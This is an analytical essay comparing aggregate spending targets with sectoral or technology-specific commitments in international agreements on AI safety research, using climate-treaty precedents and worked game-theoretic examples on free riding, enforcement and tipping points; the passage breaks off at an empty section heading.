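# Sectoral and aggregate commitments in international agreements on AI safety research

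## What is the choice between sectoral and aggregate commitments?

AI safety research aims to assess, prevent or limit harm from AI systems. Governments that want more of it can make commitments to one another, as they have done over greenhouse gases and the ozone layer. These commitments take two basic forms. In an aggregate commitment, states promise a total effort, for example a fixed share of what they spend on AI research, and each state decides how to use the money. In a sectoral commitment, they promise particular pieces of work, such as a set of tests that every state can run on new AI models. The choice affects each state's incentives and how easily other states can check what it does.

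Climate negotiators have faced a similar choice since the late 1980s. Bodansky (2007), in *International Sectoral Agreements in a Post-2012 Climate Framework*, describes whether to treat climate change as a whole or sector by sector as a recurring policy question. Barrett and Toman (2010) compared the two approaches in *Contrasting future paths for an evolving global climate regime* and concluded that national totals may be more cost-effective, but that a loose set of smaller agreements, each with its own means of enforcement, would probably sustain larger cuts in emissions overall. It is not known whether a similar result holds for AI safety research.

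### The two forms, and a special case

An aggregate target is a commitment to one total, which each party (a state that has joined the agreement) can meet however it chooses. Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries accepted economy-wide limits on six major greenhouse gases, and each could make its cuts wherever they cost least. Scientists have made similar but non-binding proposals for AI safety research. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), according to the organisers' announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). IDAIS (2023) called on leading AI developers to put at least a third of their AI research and development spending into safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and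 governance in at least the same proportion. A week earlier, a paper by leading AI researchers had recommended the same fraction for both companies and governments, Insurance Journal (2023) reported.

A sectoral commitment covers one part of the problem, such as one industry, one gas or one area of safety research. In one of Bodansky's examples, the countries that make or buy many cars agree on common fuel economy standards. The equivalent for safety research might be a promise to develop shared tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. The Paris call of 9 November 2026 comes close to such a promise. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) reports that the leaders of six states and a group of AI companies pledged to create a common framework for evaluating advanced models. According to Libnanews' *International security of the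 AI* (2026), however, the French communiqué contained neither a timetable nor sanctions.

A technology-based commitment is a narrower kind of sectoral commitment in which states promise to develop or adopt a named technology, standard or method. The Belfer Center's *A Portfolio System of Climate Treaties*, which summarises a 2008 proposal by the economist Scott Barrett, describes one for climate, under which every new coal-fired power station would have to capture and store its carbon dioxide, but only while enough countries took part. For safety research, states could promise to develop hardware that lets a company or a government prove it is honouring a commitment without exposing its secrets. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes such hardware among its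 research directions.

The distinction between sectoral and aggregate commitments is less clear than the definitions suggest. The Kyoto Protocol's national emissions totals left out fuel for international aviation and shipping, partly because negotiators found it hard to assign those emissions to particular countries. A sectoral agreement can also contain a total of its own, such as an emissions limit for the electricity industry. Similarly, a commitment to spend a tenth of all AI research money on model testing would look aggregate to the people who do the testing, because it covers their whole field, but sectoral to other AI researchers.

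### Three meanings of "sectoral"

Much confusion comes from the word "sectoral", which people use for at least three ways of dividing a problem.

In climate policy, "sector" usually refers to an industry or a use, such as cement, steel or road transport. Some AI research pledges also focus on particular uses. UA.News' *UAE and dozens of countries sign AI safety declaration for children* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and several safety organisations pledged €8 million at the Paris Peace Forum for research and tools to study how AI affects child development. A government that funded research on AI in hospitals would divide the problem in the same way.

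Safety researchers more often divide their work by research area. The Singapore document lists four: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they exist, and making society more resilient when prevention fails. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers a different four: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluation. One research area can apply to many uses. A better way to test whether a model hides its abilities would be equally useful to a hospital regulator and a cyber-defence agency, so two states could fund the same study, one under the heading of health and the other under evaluation.

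"Sectoral" can also refer to a single technology or standard. In *International technology-oriented agreements to address global climate change* (2006), De Coninck, Fischer and colleagues sort such agreements into four types: knowledge sharing, joint research and demonstration, technology transfer to other countries, and mandates or incentives to use a technology. These types do not include emission targets for whole industries. Bodansky's category is wider. His hypothetical transport treaty combines a long-term emissions goal, standards for vehicles and fuels, and a joint research programme.

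Division by research area matters most for promises of safety research, and division by single technology is its narrowest form. Voluntary schemes within an industry are also called "sectoral", but they are not promises between governments. Bodansky mentions one in which ten cement companies, together accounting for about a quarter of world production, set out to reduce their emissions.

### Why states underfund research that everyone can use

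States need an agreement because safety research is at least partly a public good, meaning that everyone can use it without using it up and nobody can easily keep it from others. Whiteside (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives the classic example of a lighthouse, whose light benefits every ship. A published method for testing AI models works in much the same way. The difficulty is free riding, or enjoying what others supply without contributing. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the idea to AI: whoever takes a safety measure bears its cost while everyone benefits, so each company or state has a reason to wait for the others.

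Suppose five states could fund a research project that costs 3 and is worth 1 to each of them, in any unit of money. Together they would gain 5 for an outlay of 3, so the project is worth funding. But a state that paid for it alone would spend 3 to gain 1. The table shows what happens when several states split the cost equally.

| States that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each state that does not pay |
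|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | (none left out) |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 1 |

If all five states pay, each ends up 0.40 better off. But any one of them would do better by staying out if the other four carried on, because it would gain 1 without paying. The other four probably would carry on, since each still gains 0.25, so they would find it hard to make a credible threat to cancel the project. If a second state leaves, the remaining three only break even and may well give up.

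In *Getting to Zero*, a set of slides on climate technology treaties, Barrett (2022) states that countries need to cooperate on research when it costs more than it is worth to any one of them but less than it is worth to all of them together. For *n* countries that each gain a benefit *b* from research with cost *c*, the condition is *b* < *c* < *nb*, which in the example is 1 < 3 < 5.

Unlike in the example, the benefits of real safety research may be very unequal. If the project were worth 4 to one large state, that state would pay for it alone, and the other four would free ride without harming the project. Blomquist and colleagues call states in this position a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson, and think great powers might supply some AI safety in this way. An agreement that only required such a state to do what it would have done anyway would produce no additional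 research. States and companies can also keep a finding secret, and the finding is then no longer a public good. They may have reason to do so because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, some safety work also makes AI systems more capable. Nobody has measured the equivalents of 3 and 1 for any actual programme.

### Inputs, outputs and keeping to a promise

States can commit to research inputs, such as money, staff or computing power, or to outputs, such as a test, a method or a published finding. De Coninck and colleagues cite the funding commitments for ITER, the international fusion project, which are inputs. So are most of the recent pledges listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), among them grants from the UK AI Security Institute of up to £200,000 each and £4 million in total. The same list includes $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, but that pledge is for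 "causes including" technical work on resilience to AI, so the total does not show how much will go to research. Observers often count both inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of countries, has indicators for dedicated government funding, published research and participation in joint evaluations.

The distinction limits the climate analogy. Kyoto's totals measured a result, since they counted tonnes of the gases that do the damage. Safety research has no comparable unit that can be added up across a country's laboratories, so in practice an aggregate target has to be for money, people or computing time. Negotiators who want to promise research outcomes have to name particular ones, which already takes them towards sectoral commitments.

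Whatever form a commitment takes, its value also depends on verification, enforcement and leakage. Verification means the methods one party uses to gain justified confidence that another is keeping its commitment. Engineers also use the word for checking that a system meets its specification, which is how the Singapore AI Safety Institute defines it. Enforcement is whatever makes it worthwhile for a state to join an agreement and comply with it. In the five-state example, it would have to outweigh the gain from staying out. Leakage is the part of an agreement's effect that is offset by changes elsewhere, as when limits on steelworks in one country shift production to another.

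### Agreement A and Agreement B

Under a hypothetical Agreement A, each party would spend at least 10 per cent of its AI research budget on safety. Under a hypothetical Agreement B, each party would deliver specified work in three areas: model evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and tends to do; incident analysis, which studies accidents and misuse; and verification technology, which states could use to check one another's commitments on AI. All three areas resemble directions that the Singapore document describes as recurring across its policy areas.

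A state with an AI research budget of $2 billion would owe $200 million a year under Agreement A. It could spend all of that on studying the inner workings of AI models, which would satisfy Agreement A but deliver nothing that Agreement B requires. A second state with the same budget and an excellent testing laboratory might deliver everything required under Agreement B for $60 million, which is 3 per cent of its budget and well short of the amount required under Agreement A. Either agreement would also need a definition of safety research, and what counts as safety research is disputed.

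Agreement A is an aggregate commitment about inputs, and Agreement B is a sectoral commitment about outputs. If Agreement B turned out to be easier to check, the comparison alone could not show whether the reason was that it names the areas or that it counts results. Other combinations are possible. The €8 million for research on child development is a sectoral promise of inputs. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) combined a total with a named area by proposing international funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and would pay for basic safety research as well as work on verification methods.

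### Restricting an activity and promising one

Very little has been written on this exact choice for safety research, and the nearest work addresses other questions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) is an economics study of who should pay for the computing power that safety research uses, and when. Proposals for AI treaties, such as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), are mostly about limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers draft treaty language for stopping a technology, and RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is about checking compliance with rules on large-scale development and deployment. Much of the argument therefore has to rely on climate and ozone treaties, an analogy that has one large weakness.

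A climate target restricts an activity, while a research commitment promises one. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* treats the two separately, with one chapter on "agreeing what states ought not to do" and another on "agreeing what states ought to do". A country can meet an emissions limit by accident, such as when a recession closes its factories, but it can't keep a promise of research unless somebody does the work. Exceeding an emissions limit is a breach whatever the cause, whereas a missing research result could mean that a government never tried, or that a good team tried for three years and found nothing.

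Research spending also adds up differently from emissions cuts. If five states each cut a million tonnes, the total cut is five million, but if they each pay for the same study, they have little more than one study, apart from the value of checking one another's work. Barrett's book distinguishes public goods that depend on the combined efforts of all states from those that a single best effort can supply, and many research findings are of the second kind. This weakens the case for judging an agreement by the sum of what its parties spend.

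Agreement A does slightly restrict other AI research, because it sets safety spending as a share of the total. A state that spends $150 million of its $2 billion AI research budget on safety can reach 10 per cent by moving $50 million from other AI research into safety, or by cutting other AI research by $500 million and keeping safety spending the same. Some supporters of an agreement might welcome the cut, but it would not produce any additional safety research.

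The logic of free riding also applies to AI safety research, since it depends only on who pays and who benefits. In most other respects, the closest precedents are the parts of climate policy in which states promised research, and their record justifies only modest expectations. De Coninck and colleagues assessed sixteen existing and proposed technology agreements and judged that those for research or sharing knowledge would do little for the environment on their own, because a new technology doesn't cut emissions until people use it. The Singapore document describes a similar gap between research and use in AI. It says that many recent incidents were preventable with methods that already existed.

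## What is the case for a single aggregate target?

Supporters of an aggregate target argue mainly from cost. If states care about the size of the total and not where each part comes from, they will pay least by letting each party work wherever its own costs are lowest. Critics accept this. In the Belfer Center paper, Barrett argues for replacing Kyoto's single climate agreement with many separate ones, but he grants that Kyoto's approach has "one great virtue" in promoting cost-effective cuts.

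### Meeting a total at the lowest cost

A country meets a total target at the lowest cost when the last unit of effort costs the same in every sector. Suppose the last tonne of emissions a country avoids costs $50 at its steelworks and $20 at its power stations. If the steelworks emit one tonne more and the power stations one tonne less, the country still meets its total and saves $30. It can repeat the swap until the cheap cuts at the power stations run out and the two costs are equal. Separate quotas for steel and electricity would prevent these swaps.

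In 1990 the US Congress applied this principle to sulphur dioxide. It capped total emissions from large plants at about half the 1980 level, gave each plant a portion and let the operators trade, so that an operator facing expensive cuts could pay another to cut more. The law inspired the design of the Kyoto Protocol, according to the Belfer Center paper. Under Kyoto, countries could trade emissions, offset one gas with another and count new forests against industrial emissions. Barrett objects that the American law worked because a government enforced it, and no government has authority over the parties to a treaty.

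The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose two parties want results in both evaluations and interpretability (the study of how a model works inside). One party is good at evaluations and bad at interpretability, and the other is the reverse.

| | Cost of one evaluation result | Cost of one interpretability result |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Party 2 | 3 | 1 |

Under a quota of one result per area, each party spends 1 + 3 = 4, so the four results cost 8 in total. If each party instead promises any two results, Party 1 produces two evaluation results for 2 and Party 2 produces two interpretability results for 2. Together they produce the same four results at a total cost of 4.

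A spending target turns the saving into extra research. If each party must spend 4 but can choose the area, Party 1 produces four evaluation results and Party 2 produces four interpretability results. Together they produce eight results with the same money that produced four under quotas.

This example assumes that the parties share their findings, that a second result costs no more than the first, that no two results are duplicates, and that the parties have opposite strengths. Suppose instead that both can produce an evaluation result for 1 and an interpretability result for 3. If each promises any two results, they will produce four evaluation results for 4 and no interpretability results. Under quotas, they would produce two of each for 8. The free choice saves 4, but whether that is worth it depends on how much the parties wanted the two interpretability results.

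Climate negotiators mostly avoid this problem because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Research results have no common unit. The parties could invent one by agreeing, say, that an interpretability result counts as four evaluation results, and both would then find interpretability the easier way to earn credit. But they would have to negotiate a weight for every area, which is much of the work of writing a sectoral agreement.

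Freedom to choose an area also doesn't help a party that is worse at everything. Suppose each result, of either kind, costs Party 1 1 unit and Party 2 3 units. If each party promises two results, the total cost is 2 + 6 = 8 whatever they choose. It falls to 4 only if Party 2 can meet its promise by paying Party 1 to do the work. To get the full saving, an agreement would therefore need some form of trading, or at least credit for research that a party funds abroad.

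### Leaving the choice of research open

The cost argument assumes that a party knows what a result will cost, but in research it often doesn't. Supporters of an aggregate target can argue that if nobody knows which research will pay off, an agreement should not decide at signing which research to pursue. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) list nine areas that need work, from the robustness of AI systems in new situations to society's defences against misuse. They say that some of these may need breakthroughs, and that they do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

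Suppose an agreement provides 10 units of money a year for ten years, split equally between two areas, and after three years one area turns out to be a dead end. With fixed quotas, the useful area receives 5 units a year, for a total of 50. With a single aggregate target, the parties can move all the money to the useful area, which then receives 15 units in the first three years and 70 in the next seven, for a total of 85. Achieving this requires researchers to recognise the dead end and funders to move the money in response. A sectoral agreement with a review every three years could do equally well, but only if all the parties agreed on the revision.

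An aggregate target also covers every area of research. A state that made a breakthrough in interpretability would get no credit for it under Agreement B, while Agreement A would cover that work and any in areas nobody has thought of yet. However, an eligible area can still receive no money, as happened to interpretability when both parties found evaluations cheap.

The economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* gives some support for fixing the total first. In one exercise, a regulator has to set constant shares of an AI company's computing power for safety research, capabilities research and customers before learning how well safety research works. Committing early does almost as well as waiting to find out, unless safety work also makes AI systems more capable. But the result comes from a simulation of one company with largely assumed numbers. It concerns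 the split between safety and everything else, so it cannot show whether governments should leave the split among areas of safety research open.

### One number to compare and raise

Percentages are easy to compare. If one state spends 4 per cent of its AI research budget on safety and another spends 9 per cent, a minister or a journalist can see which is doing less. Comparing six evaluation reports from one state with a new verification device from another requires experts, who may disagree. But a party can raise its percentage by relabelling other work as safety research.

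Setting the target as a percentage of each party's budget also makes clear what each party owes. The Belfer Center paper describes a 1988 conference in Toronto whose participants wanted global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 20 per cent by 2005. By 2004 emissions had risen by 32 per cent. Barrett's explanation is that no single country is responsible for a goal that all countries share. Governments that promised a joint total of $5 billion for safety research would face the same difficulty until they agreed how much each would pay. If each party promised a tenth of its budget instead, its share would already be set.

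Parties can raise an aggregate target in later rounds. Negotiators meant Kyoto to be the first of a series, with new national targets for each five-year period from 2013. But a target that starts low and rises may be badly timed for safety research. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, knowledge gained early reduces all later danger. Under the paper's main assumptions, the best plan starts with a high ratio of computing for safety to computing for customers and lets the ratio fall.

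### A share or a fixed amount

An aggregate target can be a share of spending or a fixed amount of money. The difference matters mainly when budgets are unstable, as AI budgets have been. The table shows a state whose AI research budget starts at $2 billion, doubles each year and then collapses.

| Year | AI research budget | Safety spending under a 10% share | Safety spending under a fixed amount | Fixed amount as a share of the budget |
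|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | $200 million | $200 million | 10% |
| 2 | $4 billion | $400 million | $200 million | 5% |
| 3 | $8 billion | $800 million | $200 million | 2.5% |
| 4 | $16 billion | $1.6 billion | $200 million | 1.25% |
| 5 | $1 billion | $100 million | $200 million | 20% |

Computing power can grow faster than this. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites accounts that the AI company Anthropic doubled its spending on computing power about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If a company's computing power grew at that rate, a constant 5 per cent share for safety would also double every six months. Government testing bodies, by contrast, usually have fixed budgets. The UK AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million and its American equivalent has $10 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

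A pledge stated as a percentage can still be a fixed amount. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to safety research was 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured "to date", so it did not grow with later purchases. If a company's computing power doubled every six months, a fifth of its original stock would be less than 0.1 per cent of its total after four years.

Whether a fixed amount or a share of spending is better depends on how the need for safety research grows. If the task were a settled list of tests, a fixed amount would cover it, and a share of rising spending would eventually pay for more than was needed. If larger AI systems require larger experiments, safety spending has to keep pace. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes, but does not show, that safety learning depends on the share of computing power rather than the amount, which fits the second case. A fixed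 amount also protects research in a slump. In year 5 of the table, safety spending under the share falls to half its original level, although the AI systems of the boom years would still be in use. The parties could guard against both problems by promising 10 per cent or $200 million, whichever was larger.

### The proposals for a third

The best-known aggregate proposals for safety research date from 2023 and 2024, and all of them set the target at a third. Their wording differs in ways that would matter in a treaty. CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, published the full text of the first IDAIS statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The scientists wanted "a minimum spending commitment" from companies. For governments they wrote only "in at least the same proportion", which could mean a third of public AI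 research budgets or of some other total. Governments could also count governance research, while the wording for companies mentions only safety. The scientists' reason was that adequate safety would require "immense research progress".

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called on "AI developers and government funders" alike to invest at least a third of their AI research and development budgets in safety, because the field would need more money to grow.

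Bengio and colleagues gave the fullest reasons. In the final version of their paper, published in *Science* in May 2024, they asked "major tech companies and public funders" to spend the third on the nine areas on their list and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use", which is broader than safety alone. They argued that the stakes were high and the existing effort small, with an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealing with safety. They also described a third as comparable to what the same organisations spent on capabilities. But if capabilities research took the rest of the budget, it would receive twice as much as safety. The two would be comparable only if another third went to something else.

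None of the three texts bases the one-third figure on an estimate of how much research is needed. The figure is best understood as a call for rough parity. The scientists also addressed the organisations that spend the money, and did not propose a treaty obligation. A government could fairly easily promise a third of its own research grants, but it would probably have to pass a law to promise a third of what private companies spend.

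The IDAIS proposal of September 2024 for international funds included no figure. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggested one for computing power instead of money. Its *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the United States require AI companies to use a minimum share of their computing power, for example 25 per cent, for safety research that they publish. Companies could also donate the computing power to non-profit safety groups, which is a limited form of the trading described earlier. The group would start at about 5 per cent, a level low enough to be tolerable even if companies effectively used it all for capabilities. It calls its ideas tentative and offers them first for domestic law, then as promising options for international use.

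The AI Futures Project's target of 25 per cent is more demanding than the scientists' target of a third, because it applies to all computing power, including what companies use to serve customers, and not just to research budgets. In the group's worked example, 70 per cent of computing power goes to customers, 25 per cent to safety research and 5 per cent to capabilities research, so safety takes five-sixths of all research computing. A third of research computing would be only 10 per cent of the total. Judging by one company, current practice is far below either target. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* reports that safety work took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing in one week of 2026.

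The choice of total also affects where the computing power for extra safety research comes from. The same study starts with a company that uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. To make safety a third of its research computing, the company could move 20 percentage points from customers to safety, or only about 13 points from capabilities, because the second option also reduces the rest of the research total. A target for safety's share of all computing power would require moving the same amount from either source. The study finds that drawing on either source can be the more efficient way to reduce danger, depending largely on whether customers could later use the computing power that capabilities research no longer needed.

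The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a trigger instead of a standing share. Once automated AI research passed a set risk threshold, incentives would shift resources from the riskiest activities either to wider use of existing AI or to making further automation safer. This would avoid spending on a danger that never arrived, but safety research takes time, and money released at the threshold might come too late to help much.

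### Effort and results

A spending share measures effort rather than results, so a government could spend a third of its AI research budget on safety for ten years without making anyone safer. Supporters can reply that a government controls its budget but not what its scientists discover. If states had to promise results, cautious ones would promise only what they already knew how to produce, and the hardest problems would go unfunded.

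The reply is convincing for discoveries but less so for routine work. A laboratory that already has a suitable test can promise to run it on every major new model, and a government can promise to publish an analysis of each serious incident. States that want this kind of work can commit to doing it instead of only promising money.

Spending may also be a poor guide to how much researchers learn. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes that half of safety learning at the starting share needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns. By its formula, doubling safety's share of computing power from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it from 5 per cent to a third does not quite double the rate of learning. Other assumptions would give other numbers, but if returns diminish at all, a state that spends twice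 as much as its neighbour probably contributes less than twice as much to safety.

Governments can also pay for results without promising to achieve them. Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. These are hard to count toward a spending target. A state that offered $100 million for solving a hard problem would spend nothing until somebody won, and could miss its target every year until then. The parties would have to decide in advance whether money set aside for a prize counts as spent.

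## What is the case for separate commitments by sector or technology?

The argument from cost assumes that states will keep their promises. Barrett doubts this, and his case for separate agreements starts from that doubt. No government stands above the parties, so the treaty itself has to give them reasons to join and comply. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that Kyoto's all-in-one design was meant to keep costs low, at the expense of enforcement. He would enforce each separate agreement by whatever means suited it.

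### Joining, complying and doing enough

In Barrett's account, a climate treaty works only if enough countries join, the countries that join comply, and complying requires them to cut emissions substantially. Meeting only one or two of these conditions is easy. By 2008 nearly every country had joined the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and compliance was perfect, because the convention did not require any country to cut emissions.

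When a treaty discourages one form of free riding, countries tend to turn to another. If negotiators tighten the targets, some countries stay out and others join but miss them. If negotiators add penalties, countries that expect to miss their targets ask for easier ones. After the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, Canada and Japan held out for generous credit for the carbon that their land absorbs. They got the credit and joined, but the treaty then achieved less.

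Agreement A would face the same pressures. Negotiators who could not find enough signatories for a 10 per cent share could lower it to 2 per cent or drop the penalty for missing it. They could also keep the share at 10 per cent but widen the definition of safety research, which the public would be less likely to notice.

Barrett's example of effective enforcement comes from trade. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that the tariffs broke its rules. Those rules allowed the European Union to retaliate, and it prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that both parties hoped to win in the 2004 presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

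Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to consent to its next limit, so it could insist on one generous enough to cancel the penalty. Enforcement therefore depended on the offender's cooperation, whereas in the steel dispute the injured party imposed the penalty and only the offender suffered.

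Barrett traces the difference to what each treaty supplies. Trade is an exchange between two countries, and either can withhold its side. A stable climate is a public good, so nobody can withhold it from a single free rider. The same is true of published safety research. States could withhold other things, such as access to a joint testing laboratory, but the excluded state's AI systems might then be less safe, which would harm the states that excluded it.

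### How one weak part affects the rest

According to Barrett, when a single agreement covers every gas and every industry, the part that is hardest to enforce limits enforcement of the whole. Suppose the threat of losing aluminium sales would make a country clean up its smelters, but no outside threat would make it clean up its power stations. If the country has promised only a national total, it can miss the total without breaking any promise about aluminium. Other countries would have to punish it for missing the total, probably by restricting trade in general, and they might not dare. A separate aluminium agreement would get the smelters cleaned up whatever happened to the power stations.

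Forests are Barrett's main example of a weak part of a broad agreement. Fires can destroy trees that a government promised to protect, and it is hard to establish how much forest would have disappeared without the promise. He wants a separate agreement on forests so that its failures don't undermine the other commitments. The Belfer Center paper calls this preventing "cross-contamination".

The same protection could be useful for safety research. Under Agreement B, work on model evaluations could continue even if the parties disagreed about verification technology. Under Agreement A, a dispute over whether one large programme counted as safety research would put the entire percentage commitment in doubt, because every party's compliance depends on the same definition.

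### Why a trade threat suits aluminium

In a climate treaty, a border tax can cancel the cost advantage of foreign producers who face no emissions limits, and the threat of broader trade restrictions can pressure countries into joining. Both are hard to use across a whole economy. To set the border tax, officials would need to know the emissions from making every product, which can differ greatly even between identical products from the same country if their makers bought electricity from different sources.

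The broader threat doesn't need such careful calculation, but it has to be severe and believable. Barrett points out that threats usually become less believable as they become more severe. The target may also dispute others' right to punish it. The United States could say that Kyoto's base year of 1990 favoured Europe, and China could say that rich countries caused most of the problem. Sanctions might then start a trade war.

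An agreement on aluminium would avoid many of these difficulties. When Barrett wrote, twelve countries produced 82 per cent of the world's aluminium and ten companies produced more than half. Smelters used only two basic technologies, and companies with 80 per cent of world output belonged to an industry body that had already adopted voluntary targets. The parties could require all smelters to use the cleaner technology and refuse metal from those that didn't.

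The threat to refuse the metal would be credible because the parties would want to carry it out to keep their own smelters from losing business to cheaper, dirtier ones abroad. Refusing the metal would also be easier to defend as fair, since every producer would face the same standard and rich countries would cover poorer countries' extra costs. If the threat worked, nobody would have to carry it out, as happened with the trade ban in the ozone treaty.

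Barrett does not claim that this works everywhere. Countries rarely trade electricity, so a trade ban can't do much about power stations, and for these he relies mainly on domestic law. Even where countries trade heavily, the threat of a ban may fail. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found in laboratory experiments that linking trade to a public good could help or hurt, depending on the relative gains from cooperating on trade.

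Most safety research is more like electricity than aluminium, in that trade restrictions can't enforce a commitment to it. Customs officers can't turn back a country's goods for its failure to study how AI models work inside. Testing is a partial exception, because the tests apply to products that companies sell abroad. The parties to Agreement B could refuse to admit AI models that had not passed an agreed set of tests. The Belfer Center paper notes that a technical standard restricts trade automatically, and that this is legal as long as the standard does not discriminate.

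Such a rule would give companies a strong reason to run the tests, and perhaps to pay for improving them. It would do little for research on problems that nobody knows how to solve. It would also be less credible in a country whose hospitals and businesses already relied on the foreign model, because a ban would hurt them as well as the seller.

### Lower costs or larger results

Because of this difference in enforcement, Barrett and Toman conclude in *Contrasting future paths for an evolving global climate regime* that one agreement may be cheaper but several would probably sustain larger emissions cuts. This is a judgement about how the two kinds of climate regime might develop, and nobody has compared them in practice.

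In the example of evaluations and interpretability, two parties with opposite strengths could produce four results for an outlay of 4 under an aggregate target, which lets them choose their own areas, or for an outlay of 8 under quotas. Suppose each result is worth 3 to the parties together. If they keep the quotas in full, their net gain is 4 (12 minus 8). If they deliver everything they promised under the aggregate target, it is 8 (12 minus 4). But if weak enforcement of the aggregate target means that they deliver only one result, their net gain is 2 (3 minus 1). The aggregate target is better only if the parties deliver more than two of the four promised results.

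Critics who object to the extra cost of separate agreements therefore have to show that the cheaper agreement would hold. As the Belfer Center paper notes in a footnote, doing nothing is also cost-effective. Barrett concedes that his approach falls short of the ideal, but thinks the ideal is out of reach.

### When each adopter makes the next more willing

Some technologies might need little enforcement, because they become more attractive as more countries use them. An electric car is more useful in a country whose neighbours also have charging points. In Barrett's historical example, once enough countries required oil tankers to have separate tanks for oil and ballast water, and later double hulls, other countries had more reason to do the same.

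In his 2022 slides, Barrett models this as a game. Every country starts with a cheap, polluting technology and can switch to a clean one that costs more. Each additional country that switches reduces the cost for the rest. If this effect is weak, every country prefers to let others switch, but if it is strong enough, a country wants to switch once enough others have.

A small example shows how this could work for AI. Five states can each adopt a safeguard that is worth 2 a year to the state that adopts it. It costs 6 a year, minus 1 for every other state that has adopted it. If *k* other states have adopted it, a state gains 2 − (6 − *k*), or *k* − 4, a year by adopting it. The last two columns of the table show what happens if joint research cuts the cost by 2.

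| Other states that have adopted | Cost before research | Net gain from adopting | Cost after research | Net gain from adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −4 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 | 5 | −3 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Before the research there are two stable outcomes. If no state has adopted the safeguard, none will, because a state that adopted it alone would lose 4. If all five have adopted it, each breaks even and none would gain by dropping it. The tipping point, the number of adopters beyond which every remaining state gains by adopting too, is four, the highest possible with five states. This makes full adoption fragile, because even a slight drop in the payoff from adopting would give every state a reason to leave.

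States might still want an outcome in which all five only break even, because one state's safeguard may also protect the others. If each adoption is worth 1 to each of the other states, full adoption leaves every state 4 better off than no adoption. This benefit doesn't change the figures in the table, because a state receives it whether or not it adopts the safeguard itself.

### Research that changes the game

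The research lowers the tipping point from four to two. If three states adopt the safeguard together, each has two fellow adopters and breaks even. The fourth state then gains 1 by joining, and the fifth gains 2. Once all five have adopted, each gains 2 from its own safeguard, so none has a reason to leave. Research that cut the cost by only 1 would have lowered the tipping point to three.

The research also makes switching less risky. A state that thinks each of the others has an even chance of adopting will expect two of them to adopt. By adopting itself, it would expect to lose 2 before the research and break even afterwards.

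Barrett's slides call this strategic research, which countries fund to change one another's incentives as well as to save money. Its effect on incentives depends on how much it reduces the safeguard's cost. If the safeguard had initially cost 8 instead of 6, a state would lose at least 2 by adopting it, even if all the others had done so. Cutting that cost by 1 would not persuade any state to adopt the safeguard, but cutting it by 4 would create a tipping point of two.

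Under the proposed treaty for a switch, countries first decide whether to join, the parties then decide together whether to switch, and finally each non-party decides for itself. The parties switch only if there are enough of them to pass the tipping point, so no country risks switching almost alone. In Barrett's model, when a universal switch is both stable and efficient, every country joins and switches. *tipping climate negotiations (2012)* uses the term "tipping set" for a group whose move leads all the others to follow, and argues that climate negotiations have one. In the example, any three states form such a group after the research.

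Strategic research can remove the temptation to free ride on adoption, but states may still be tempted to free ride on the research itself, because somebody has to pay for it. Suppose the research costs 8 and takes the five states from no adoption to full adoption. Each state then gains 6, of which 2 comes from its own safeguard and 4 from those of the others. No state would spend 8 alone to gain 6. As in the earlier example of five states, all would gain by sharing the cost, but a state that left the other four to pay would keep the full 6.

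### An experimental test

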